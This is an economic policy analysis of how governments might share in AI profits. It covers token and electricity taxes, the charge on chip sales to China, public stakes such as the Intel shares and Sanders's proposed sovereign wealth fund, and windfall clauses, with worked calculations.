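Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" to the news outlet Axios in May 2025. The government would take perhaps 3% of what an AI company earns each time someone uses its model. That October, Anthropic listed taxes on computing or token generation among measures to consider if AI displaces many workers.

Despite its name, Amodei's proposal is a charge on revenue, which is a better base than a count of tokens. A fee of 10 cents per million tokens would add 1% to the price of a model priced at $10 per million, but double the price of one priced at 10 cents. Valenti (2026), in *The Intelligence Dividend*, estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls roughly tenfold a year, so a fixed fee that was trivial at first would soon be prohibitive. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, and could lower their bill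 by making each token longer.

A 3% charge on the $11.4 billion a year that the example campus needs to break even would raise $342 million a year. Charging the cloud company and then the AI company that rents from it would tax the same computing twice. Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing the computing that businesses use applies here too. A tax on household subscriptions, however, would be an ordinary consumption tax, which they favor.

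Chicago's lease transaction tax covers cloud services used in the city, wherever the servers are. The rate rose from 9% to 11% in 2025 and to 15% in 2026. Because the tax depends on where the customer is, a cloud company cannot avoid it by moving its servers to Indiana, and the tax gives it no reason to keep them out of Chicago. However, local businesses probably bear most of the cost. A tax like this would also raise little money for a rural county that hosts many servers but has few of the customers.

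### Public land

A government that owns the site can put the charge in the lease, without a new tax. In 2025 the US Air Force invited developers to bid to lease land on five bases, under a statute that requires at least fair market rent, in cash or in kind. That minimum is low for ordinary land.

Federal law goes further with wind and solar farms on public land, which owe 3.9% of gross sales or a rent based on acreage, whichever is higher. From 2026, the state and the county each receive a quarter of the money. The same 3.9% would cost the example campus $445 million a year at break-even, which a developer would accept only for a site worth the extra expense. Five years of the charge would cost less than leaving a finished campus idle for three months, so public land might command it if a grid connection were available there well before one at rival sites, but not otherwise.

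### The charge on chips sold to China

The closest thing the United States has to a national royalty on AI is its share of certain chip sales to China. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of two AI chips, the H20 and the MI308, in return for export licenses. In December he offered to license a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25% share.

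The charge's legal basis was weak because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export license applications. In January 2026 the administration turned the charge into a 25% import duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and the new export rules require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go on to China, so they enter the country and the duty applies. Critics can still argue that a duty on goods headed abroad is in effect an export tax, but the companies best placed to sue want the licenses.

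The other objection concerns security. A payment to the Treasury does not make the chips safer to sell if they would help China's military, and there is little reason to require a license if they would not. A government that earns money from each sale also has a reason to approve more sales.

The sums were small up to early 2026. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, 15% of which would be $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the following quarter, 15% of which would be $59 million. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200s licensed for China and did not know whether China would let them in.

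Still, the charge targets rent well. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs, so it could give up 25 cents and still want the sale. It cannot get an American export license from anyone else, whereas a data center developer can usually find another county. The administration exempted chips for American data centers from the duty. At 25%, the duty on the $26 billion of equipment in the example campus would have been $6.5 billion, or $1.3 billion a year over five years.

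### Valenti's electricity fee

Jason Valenti, a product manager in Pennsylvania's coal country, proposes a national version of the electricity charge. Facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts and are filled mainly with AI chips would pay $2 to $5 per megawatt-hour into a permanent fund owned by all citizens. Affiliated sites would count together, so a company could not avoid the charge by building many small ones. Valenti expects most of the fund's money to come eventually from a separate share of extreme profits.

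Valenti's example is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where one group owns the buildings, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI rents the computing. At full size the campus would use 9 to 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and owe $18 to $20 million at the $2 rate, about 4% of its power bill. The companies involved have changed repeatedly since construction began, but there is always an account holder to bill, which Virginia's law also relies on.

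Some of Valenti's supporting figures are doubtful. The proposal gives the cost of the $2 fee as both 0.2 cents and 0.5 cents per chip-hour. The lower figure fits a chip drawing about one kilowatt, while the higher one fits Abilene, where the whole campus draws about three kilowatts per chip. Valenti also says that ordinary differences in power prices between regions are 20 to 50 times the fee. That would be 4 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the upper end exceeds the full price of power in Epoch's model. A utility-owned meter also doesn't measure power generated on site, which Virginia had to cover separately.

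Valenti expects the fee to raise $1–5 billion a year worldwide by 2030, and calls this a rounding error when spread across a national population. A shorter version of the proposal, posted to invite criticism, describes the money as enough to build the fund and set a precedent. Yet the proposal dismisses a charge of a tenth of a cent on each request to an AI model because it would raise only $10 billion.

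### What a higher rate would do

At $3 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running at 80% of capacity would pay:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8 × $3 = $21 million a year

The example campus costs $9.9 billion a year in depreciation and normal return. The table compares the charge with that cost and with the cost of a finished campus waiting for power.

| Charge per megawatt-hour | Raised per year | Share of yearly capital cost | Delay that would cost as much as five years of the charge |
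| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | $21 million | 0.2% | 4 days |
| $11 (Virginia) | $77 million | 0.8% | 2 weeks |
| $50 | $350 million | 3.5% | 2 months |
| $143 | $1 billion | 10% | 6 months |

The $3 charge is too small to affect where a developer builds. At $50, moving to an untaxed state would save $350 million a year, more than twice the campus's entire tax bill in Epoch's model, so a developer would keep the taxed site only if getting power in the untaxed state took much longer. Virginia would have to charge about $37 to recover what its sales tax exemption costs, assuming no data centers left. Valenti accepts that a high charge would drive developers away and says the rate must stay trivial. A national charge would be harder to avoid, but a company could still train its models in another country with spare power.

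An electricity charge, like a royalty, does not depend on profit. A campus with contracts worth $12 billion a year earns $0.6 billion of rent, so it could pay the $50 rate but would lose money at $143. If every campus paid $143, the price of computing would have to rise about 9% above the break-even level before anyone built another, and users would pay most of the charge. During a shortage, owners would bear more of it because customers are already paying as much as they will for the existing capacity. The burden of a charge introduced during a shortage can therefore shift from owners to customers once the shortage ends, without any change in the law.

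Supporters answer that a charge on electricity is simple and hard to evade, because a company can't assign a substation to an Irish subsidiary as it can its software. Virginia passed its tax in June and was collecting it by September, which is very fast for a new tax. But it raised only a quarter of the expected money, so even a charge based on meter readings needs an accurate list of who owes it.

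## What would public shareholdings in AI companies yield?

A tax on a data center campus's electricity or chips reaches only the part of an AI business that is tied to a location. Most of the rent probably goes to the shareholders of companies that design chips and models. A government that owned some of those shares would gain along with the other owners, by an amount that depended on the size of its stake and the price it paid.

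### How a government acquires shares

Suppose a company is worth 100 and has 100 shares, each worth 1. If the government buys 10 new shares for 10, the company has 110 shares and is worth 110, so the existing owners lose nothing. The government gains nothing at first either, because it has swapped cash for shares of equal value. The market price already includes whatever rent investors expect, so the shares should earn only a normal return.

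A government can also convert a grant into shares. If it promises a grant of 10 to a company with 100 shares worth 1 each, the owners expect their shares to be worth 1.10 each. If it then demands 10 new shares in return for the grant, each share is worth 1. The existing owners are 10 worse off than they expected, but no worse off than if the government had never offered the grant.

With a donation, the government pays nothing. To give the public 5%, the company issues 5.26 new shares, which is 5% of the new total of 105.26. The existing owners then hold 95% of a company still worth 100, so they lose 5. A tax paid in stock works the same way, except that the company has no choice. For any target share:

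new shares = existing shares × target share ÷ (1 − target share)

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government converted grants to the American chipmaker Intel into 433.3 million shares at a discounted price of $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in all. According to Channel News' *Trump Locks In 10% Intel Stake*, $5.7 billion of this was unpaid awards under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from the Secure Enclave defense program. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, giving the government a paper gain of $1.9 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

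Intel's other owners gave up shares worth $10.7 billion for money the company had expected to receive as grants. But Intel could not be sure the Trump administration would pay those grants, and the deal also released it from clauses that let the government reclaim earlier grants or share in profits.

The government's stake in Intel was about 9% after the new shares were issued. Officials put it at 9.9%, which is the new shares as a percentage of the roughly 4.38 billion that existed before. The shares are ordinary shares, though Fortune called them non-voting. The government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories.

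By late April 2026, the US government's stake in Intel was worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). On May 8, after Intel reached a preliminary deal to make chips for Apple, the stake's value rose to $56.5 billion, according to BeInCrypto's *Trump’s 10% Intel (INTC) Stake Gains $47 Billion After Apple Chip Deal*. That value was about $165 per American and more than six times what the government paid. President Trump told Fortune he "should have asked for more", Quartz (2026) reports.

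A large gain on one government shareholding is a poor guide to the return on the next. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury made about $12 billion on its rescue of Citigroup and lost about $10 billion on General Motors. *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has announced more than $30 billion of investments in nearly 50 deals. Some of these investments will probably fail.

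The Intel gain is also unrealized. The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* notes that the government has announced no plan to sell. Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, told Harder that he has "no idea" how a future president could sell without sinking Intel's share price. One way may be to sell in small batches, as the Treasury did with about 27% of Citigroup during 2010.

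### What Sanders's bill would take

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) as S. 4825 on June 18, 2026. Sanders calls it a 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Immediately after the tax, the Treasury must hold 50% of all shares, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones. Issuing only 50 would give the public a third of the company. The rule applies to each class of share, so the Treasury would also receive one new share for every founders' share that carries extra votes. If the company's total value did not change, the existing owners' stake would lose half its value.

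The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, the chips and equipment inside them, large AI models or advanced robotics. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a level that leading developers first reached around 2023. The definitions are broad enough that businesses engaged in "activities related to" AI data centers might include a construction company, and the robotics clause could include a maker of self-steering tractors. The tax is not limited to American companies, although the Treasury would struggle to make a Taiwanese manufacturer issue shares.

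Companies such as Amazon and Alphabet would have to split their AI business from everything else within 90 days, and the tax would fall on the AI part. By comparison, AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

Sanders's tax would continue after the first payment, although he describes it as one-time. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number free. Suppose a company is worth 200 after the first payment and has 200 shares, half owned by the Treasury. It wants to raise 40 from new investors, who will pay only 0.80 a share because the Treasury gets a free share for each one they buy. The company sells 50 shares, gives the Treasury 50, and is now worth 240 with 300 shares. The original private owners' 100 shares have fallen in value from 100 to 80, so raising 40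 cost them 20. This amounts to a 50% tax on raising money from shareholders in an industry that needs a lot of it, so companies would borrow instead where they could.

Investment funded from profits would avoid this problem. The Treasury would give up half of the dividend the company might have paid and receive half of whatever the investment earned, much as it would under a Brown tax.

Start-ups would face the tax once their sales passed $200 million. Suppose investors put 10 into each of ten start-ups, expecting nine to fail and one to be worth 150. They would get back 150 for their 100 without the bill but only 75 with it, so they would do better not to invest. A company near the threshold would also have a strong reason to hold its sales down.

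### Who would control the shares

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own AI shares themselves, and for five years after leaving they could not work for an AI company covered by the tax.

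The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. Half of the votes is enough to block a decision and would usually be enough to control the company, because the other shareholders rarely all vote the same way. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

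### Could the fund pay $1,000 a year?

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments or services such as health care and housing. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million people.

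Finding the cash would be much harder. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. Nvidia's operating income is running at about $310 billion a year, and Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses together earn about $115 billion. Most of the large builders are investing more than their operations bring in. OpenAI expects to lose about $14 billion in 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, a newsletter for investors.

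The commission could probably sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holdings each year and the remaining shares rose by more than 5%, the fund would keep its value. But the public's stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and its voting power would also fall.

The $7 trillion estimate also depends on the companies being worth as much after the tax as before. Investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors can put other goals ahead of profit and whose new shares carry a heavy tax. If values fell by 30%, the payment would be about $720. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any such losses, and the Treasury would indeed have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would bear half of every fall in value, which would shrink payments that people had come to rely on. The Treasury would also lose the tax that private owners pay on dividends and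 capital gains from the shares it took.

Many of those owners are ordinary savers. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has about $40,000 in those eight and could lose up to $20,000, though probably less because the tax would exclude their non-AI businesses. A payment of $1,000 a year is worth about $20,000 at 5% interest, enough to offset that loss. People with much more than $100,000 in shares would tend to lose from the bill, but most Americans have less than that.

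### OpenAI's offer and the White House

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. By June its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing the idea with the administration for more than a year, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI suggested donating 1–5% of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

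By July the idea had grown to include the other leading AI companies. Each would put 5% of its shares into a government fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). At the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in March, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. The shares could instead go into Trump accounts, the federal investment accounts for children, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which described the talks as very preliminary.

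Trump has spoken favorably of the idea but has not committed to it. In June he talked about making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). When TIME asked him in October about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A February 2025 White House order started planning for a national wealth fund, but WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) found no settled legal mechanism for transferring the shares. A stake of this size and regular payments to citizens would probably both need an act of Congress.

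Other companies have been less enthusiastic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies worth considering, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, an official summary of Sanders's bill of the same name. But in June 2026 Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops AI, favors federal checks for everyone to make up for jobs lost to AI, which would not require government ownership.

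Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are divided over public ownership. Jennifer Granholm, a former energy secretary, told Harder that government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice" for national security reasons. Senator Chris Van Hollen is open to stakes but wants more transparency. Casten calls buying stakes in listed companies dangerous. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party's first AI bills are to cover electricity costs, independent testing and liability for harm. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the party was still focused on preventing harm in December. S. 4825 lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of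 both chambers.

### What a smaller stake would pay

The table applies the bill's 5% payout to several stakes and divides the money among 342 million people.

| Stake | Value, $ billion | Payout a year, $ billion | Per person a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of OpenAI | 8.5 | 0.4 | $1.25 |
| 5% of OpenAI | 42.6 | 2.1 | $6 |
| Intel stake, May 2026 | 56.5 | 2.8 | $8 |
| 2% of a company worth $3 trillion | 60 | 3.0 | $9 |
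| Half of the large AI companies | 7,000 | 350 | $1,023 |

The $3 trillion example, from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), shows how little a small stake pays each person even in a very valuable company. If the leading developers were together worth several trillion dollars and each donated a 5% stake, each person would receive tens of dollars a year. People in a host community would receive the same as everyone else.

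A public stake in a company resembles a higher corporate tax rate. A company that pays the full 21% keeps $79 of every $100 of profit, and a 5% shareholder owns about $4 of that. If the public is that shareholder, its share rises from $21 to about $25, so a free 5% stake is worth roughly as much as raising the company's tax rate to 25%. A 50% stake would raise the public's share to about 60%.

Owning shares has an advantage over taxing profits when companies can postpone or avoid the tax, as the largest AI investors did in 2025. A shareholder's claim includes reinvested profits, and shifting profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country doesn't reduce it. Sanders told the Senate that stock was "far more valuable" to tax than profits, Thomson Reuters reports. However, a stake the public gets for free takes part of the normal return along with the rent. This does no harm if the investments have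 already been made and investors believe it will not happen again.

OpenAI might benefit from giving the government a 5% stake. Its other owners would gain overall if having the government as a shareholder raised the company's value by more than 5.3%. Universal Asset Owners suggests that a government stake could reassure investors about the company's value before it lists its shares. Tech Policy Press says that AI companies face a crisis of legitimacy, which a limited public stake might ease. OpenAI could also hope for gentler regulation.

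### Does the public have a claim on AI wealth?

Sanders's main argument is that companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. They paid for little of this material, so part of their apparent profit is the value of what other people supplied.

Critics can reply that training a model on a book does not use the book up, and that every engineer and novelist also draws on inherited knowledge. If drawing on that knowledge entitled the public to half of an AI company, it should also entitle the public to half of a publisher. Writers whose work a company copied without permission have a stronger claim, but the company would owe the money to them, not to everyone. The training material also came from all over the world, whereas Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States.

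Unlike earlier uses of common knowledge, AI can compete with the people who supplied that knowledge. For example, a system trained on a translator's past work may replace that translator. This is a good reason to compensate people who lose work, but equal payments to everyone are an imprecise way to do it.

Public funding of research is another argument for public shareholdings. Universities and government agencies funded the forerunner of the internet and decades of work on neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI. One objection is that governments usually publish research so that anyone can build on it, then collect their return by taxing whatever succeeds. This objection is weaker when the successful companies pay little tax.

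The public also shares the risk. If data centers fail, the Treasury and electricity customers bear part of the cost, and if AI succeeds, many workers could lose their jobs. The Congressional Research Service notes that society might bear some of the cost if the AI boom ended in a crash, as earlier booms in canals and railways did. A partner who shares the losses has a fair claim to some of the gains. This seems to be the strongest of the three grounds because it suggests how large the claim should be, with the public's share of the gains matching its share of the losses. The corporate tax already works that way for ordinary business losses, but it doesn't compensate workers who are laid off.

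Investors answer that they risked their own money when AI companies looked likely to fail. They add that users already gain a great deal from cheap services. Supporters of public ownership could accept both points and still want a share of the profits that no investor expected or needed. But nobody can identify those profits in advance, and none of these arguments justifies a public share of 50% rather than 5%.

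Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits, which would not appear in any estimate of payments per person.

### A regulator that profits from what it regulates

In 2026 the government delayed or limited the release of new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic for safety and security reasons. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would lose money each time it restricted OpenAI's models, and might gain when it restricted those of a rival it held no stake in. This conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. A safety rule that cut AI companies' value by 1% would cost the fund in Sanders's bill $70 billion and reduce every American's payment by about $10 a year. The same rule would cost a fund holding 5% of OpenAI about $0.4 billion, too little for voters to notice.

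Governments already profit from industries they regulate, through taxes, and such income can affect their conduct. Under a 1998 settlement, tobacco companies pay American states large sums each year that depend partly on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt. The states owned no shares and had no votes in the company, but more than thirty state attorneys general supported reducing the bond because a bankruptcy could have stopped the settlement payments.

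Non-voting shares would therefore leave the financial conflict in place. They address the separate worry that politicians will run the companies. American Action Forum, a conservative policy group, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. Tim Pawlenty, a former Republican governor who now heads the solar industry's trade group, worries that officials will favor "the flavor of the day company". Intel's experience suggests that politicians can put pressure on a company without voting shares. Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to go, and only weeks later the two agreed on the stake.

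Giving up the votes would also defeat much of the purpose of Sanders's bill, which is to let the public slow AI development or block harmful decisions. The bill makes the same seven commissioners responsible for both payouts and safety. To raise payouts, they should want AI companies to grow quickly, but protecting safety might require them to accept lower payouts.

Other proposals separate the government's roles as shareholder and regulator. PYMNTS summarizes one in which a separate public fund would hold the shares with limited voting rights, and firewalls would separate the fund's managers from regulators. The companies would remain fully subject to antitrust, liability and safety law. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested to Harder that a federal chief investment officer should oversee purchases and sales. Taking the same percentage of every large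 developer would also remove the government's incentive to favor one over another, but not its incentive to favor the industry as a whole.

The commissioners' independence is hard to guarantee in law. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection against dismissal for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If a president could dismiss the commissioners at will, the White House would control half of the votes in every large AI company.

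### Court challenges and moves abroad

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge S. 4825 as unconstitutional. The Constitution requires any "direct" tax other than an income tax to be divided among the states by population. If this tax were direct, California, with about 11.5% of the country's people, would owe 11.5% of it no matter how many AI companies were based there, which would make a tax on AI shares unworkable. Courts have long treated taxes on property as direct, and a company that must hand over half of its shares will argue that this is a tax on property. The bill calls the tax an excise on AI "activity", a type of tax that the Supreme Court upheld for corporations in 1911. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court deliberately left open whether Congress can tax people's holdings. Owners could also argue that the government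 is taking property without compensation, although courts rarely accept that argument against a tax.

A donation avoids most of these problems because the company consents. Its shareholders might still sue, since American courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable in size, and $42.6 billion is far more than companies ordinarily give. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh other goals against profit, and this should help it defend the gift.

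Companies might also try to leave the United States. Under the bill, an American AI company acquired by a foreign one would still count as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. It would also count if executives ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there. The rules exempt groups with substantial business in the new country. They would do little about founders who start companies abroad or investors who move their money to a developer in Paris or Beijing, though a donated 5% stake would hardly affect either decision.

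### Concentrated risk

AI shares can fall quickly. Technology stocks dropped sharply on November 5, 2026, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and doubted that AI spending would pay off, AsiaOne reports. A 13% fall, the size of Alphabet's one-day drop in October, would cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by $910 billion. The Treasury's tax revenue would probably fall at the same time, since it depends heavily on the same companies and on investors' gains.

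One argument for deliberately taking this risk is that shares in AI companies would insure workers against losing their jobs. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, wages and wage taxes will fall while the companies' profits will probably rise. The insurance fails if competition between models drives prices down to cost, because workers would still lose income but the companies would earn little rent. Most of the gain would then reach people through cheaper services.

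An AI fund could reduce the risk by gradually exchanging its shares for a broad mix of investments. Norway similarly spreads its oil money across thousands of companies worldwide. The fund would then pay out more steadily, but it would give up its votes in the AI companies and most of the insurance against lost work.

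## Would a promise to give away extreme profits hold?

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. It costs the owners very little until then, whereas giving the public shares costs them money immediately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the contract might contain.

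### A schedule tied to world output

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as a company's annual profit, before income tax, of at least 1% of the world's total output. They prefer a share of output to a fixed sum because a trillion dollars may look ordinary if AI makes the world economy grow very fast.

Under their illustrative schedule, the company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax, so the company always keeps more by earning more. The small early payments are meant to make it hard for the company to argue years later that it never meant to be legally bound.

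Valenti, whose electricity fee would feed the same fund, starts later and climbs sooner: 1% of profits above 0.25% of world output, 10% above 0.5% and 25% above 1%. Suppose world output is $110 trillion and a company earns $1.65 trillion. In billions of dollars, it owes:

(550 − 275) × 1% + (1,100 − 550) × 10% + (1,650 − 1,100) × 25% = 195

That is 12% of its profits. The table compares the two schedules at the same world output.

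| Profit, $ billion | Share of world output | Owed under O'Keefe and colleagues, $ billion | Owed under Valenti, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 275 | 0.25% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 550 | 0.5% | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,100 | 1% | 9.9 | 57.8 |
| 1,650 | 1.5% | 120 | 195 |
| 11,000 | 10% | 1,990 | 2,533 |

Valenti wrote in July 2026 that no company was near the first profit threshold, because the most profitable firms in history earn roughly $100 billion a year. Nvidia has since far exceeded that figure. It reported operating income of $63.7 billion in its second quarter and $77.5 billion in its third. Its forecast of $130 billion in fourth-quarter revenue, reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), implies about $83 billion more in operating income. If the first quarter was no better than the second, operating income for the year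 would be less than $290 billion.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026, which raises Valenti's first threshold to $316 billion. Nvidia would therefore probably owe nothing under Valenti's schedule this year, and no other AI company is close to the threshold. Four quarters of profit at the current quarter's level would put Nvidia almost exactly at the threshold for 2027. Under the older schedule, which starts at $126 billion, Nvidia would already owe up to $1.6 billion. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had crossed their lowest threshold.

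### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to reach people worldwide and sketch three bodies that could distribute it. The first is an international panel of experts that would fund whichever projects do the most good per dollar. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and the third would fund teams using AI to work on the United Nations' development goals. The panel could probably do more good per dollar than the trust, since charity evaluators rate malaria prevention above cash grants, but the trust would give ordinary people a legal right to hold its managers to account.

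Split equally, $195 billion is about $24 for each person alive, or $571 for each American. Valenti's fund would pay only citizens and spend only its investment return. At a 3% return, the first $195 billion would pay each American $17 a year. Valenti expects payments to eventually reach about $1,000 a person each year, which would take a fund of more than $11 trillion at the same return. One company contributing $195 billion a year would need nearly 60 years to fill it, and three would need about 20.

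### Why a company might sign

A company that signs benefits immediately and pays much later, if ever. It may find recruiting easier, because many AI researchers care how their employer behaves, and governments may be slower to tax or seize a company that has already promised to share. O'Keefe and colleagues give an old example of a company trying to protect itself from government action. Union Minière, a Belgian company in the Congo, made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor declined the money to avoid drawing attention to the profits.

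They also estimate the cost of signing for a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year, forever, from 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost today at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. Either sum is small for a company the size of Alphabet.

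The loss from signing is much larger for a company whose value rests on the windfall. Suppose investors give an AI developer a 10% chance of earning $1.65 trillion every year from 2036. At the same 10% discount rate, those expected profits are worth about $700 billion today, somewhat less than OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. Under Valenti's schedule, the company would give up $83 billion of that value. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as the profits became more likely. In his forum post, Valenti writes that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf".

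### What a court could order

Directors must act in the company's interests, so a shareholder could sue them for promising to give its profits away. Delaware law governs most of the large American companies that would matter here, and Delaware courts give directors wide latitude. The courts use the federal limit on deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide to whether a gift is reasonable. In the only Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum worth either 7% or 15–17% of the company's net income, depending on whose valuation is used.

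O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked sensible for a company then worth about $100 million and later yielded more than $5 billion. The argument is persuasive when the windfall has a 1% chance of arriving in 2060, but weaker when a company expects it within ten years, though public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic would find the promise easier to defend.

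A shareholder would also generally have to sue within three years of the signing, the limit Delaware courts apply to claims that directors breached their duties. Later payments under the same contract don't extend the deadline. Even if a suit succeeded, the court would hesitate to cancel the promise, because that would hurt a charity that had done nothing wrong. In the 1986 *Revlon* takeover case, the court did block contract rights that Revlon had granted to a friendly bidder, but it didn't regard the bidder as an innocent party.

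If the company refused to pay, the distributor would have to sue. American courts enforce charitable promises, but they can limit the award "as justice requires" if the charity gave nothing in return. John Bridge warned in *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem* (2022) that a distributor might therefore win its case but recover only part of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues would address this by giving the distributor duties of its own, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's giving, which turn the promise into an ordinary contract.

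The two sides could still renegotiate, since parties to a contract can normally change it whenever both agree. A distributor owed $195 billion a year might accept $50 billion rather than spend a decade in court against the richest company in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving outsiders the right to sue the distributor's managers, spreading the money among distributors in several countries, and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. They concede that a company this powerful might still find loopholes or corrupt the officials meant to enforce the clause.

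### Moving the profits elsewhere

The clause would count the profits of the parent and all its subsidiaries together, so moving income to an Irish affiliate wouldn't reduce the amount owed. Selling the AI business wouldn't help the owners either, because the clause would also take a share of the sale price. Suppose the business is worth 100 and the clause takes two-thirds of either its income or its sale price. The owners would be left with about 33 if they kept the business and 20 if they sold it for 60.

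A spin-off is harder for the contract to cover. A company can divide itself into three and give its shareholders stock in each part, and because nobody buys anything, there is no profit from a sale. Three companies earning $550 billion each would owe $8.3 billion in total under Valenti's schedule, compared with $195 billion for the undivided company. The contract would have to bind the successors and add their profits together for as long as they operated.

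### When rivals do not sign

Investors choosing between two similar developers will prefer the one that has not promised to give away extreme profits. The developer that made the promise then raises money on worse terms and may lose the race to one that didn't. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem has no solution.

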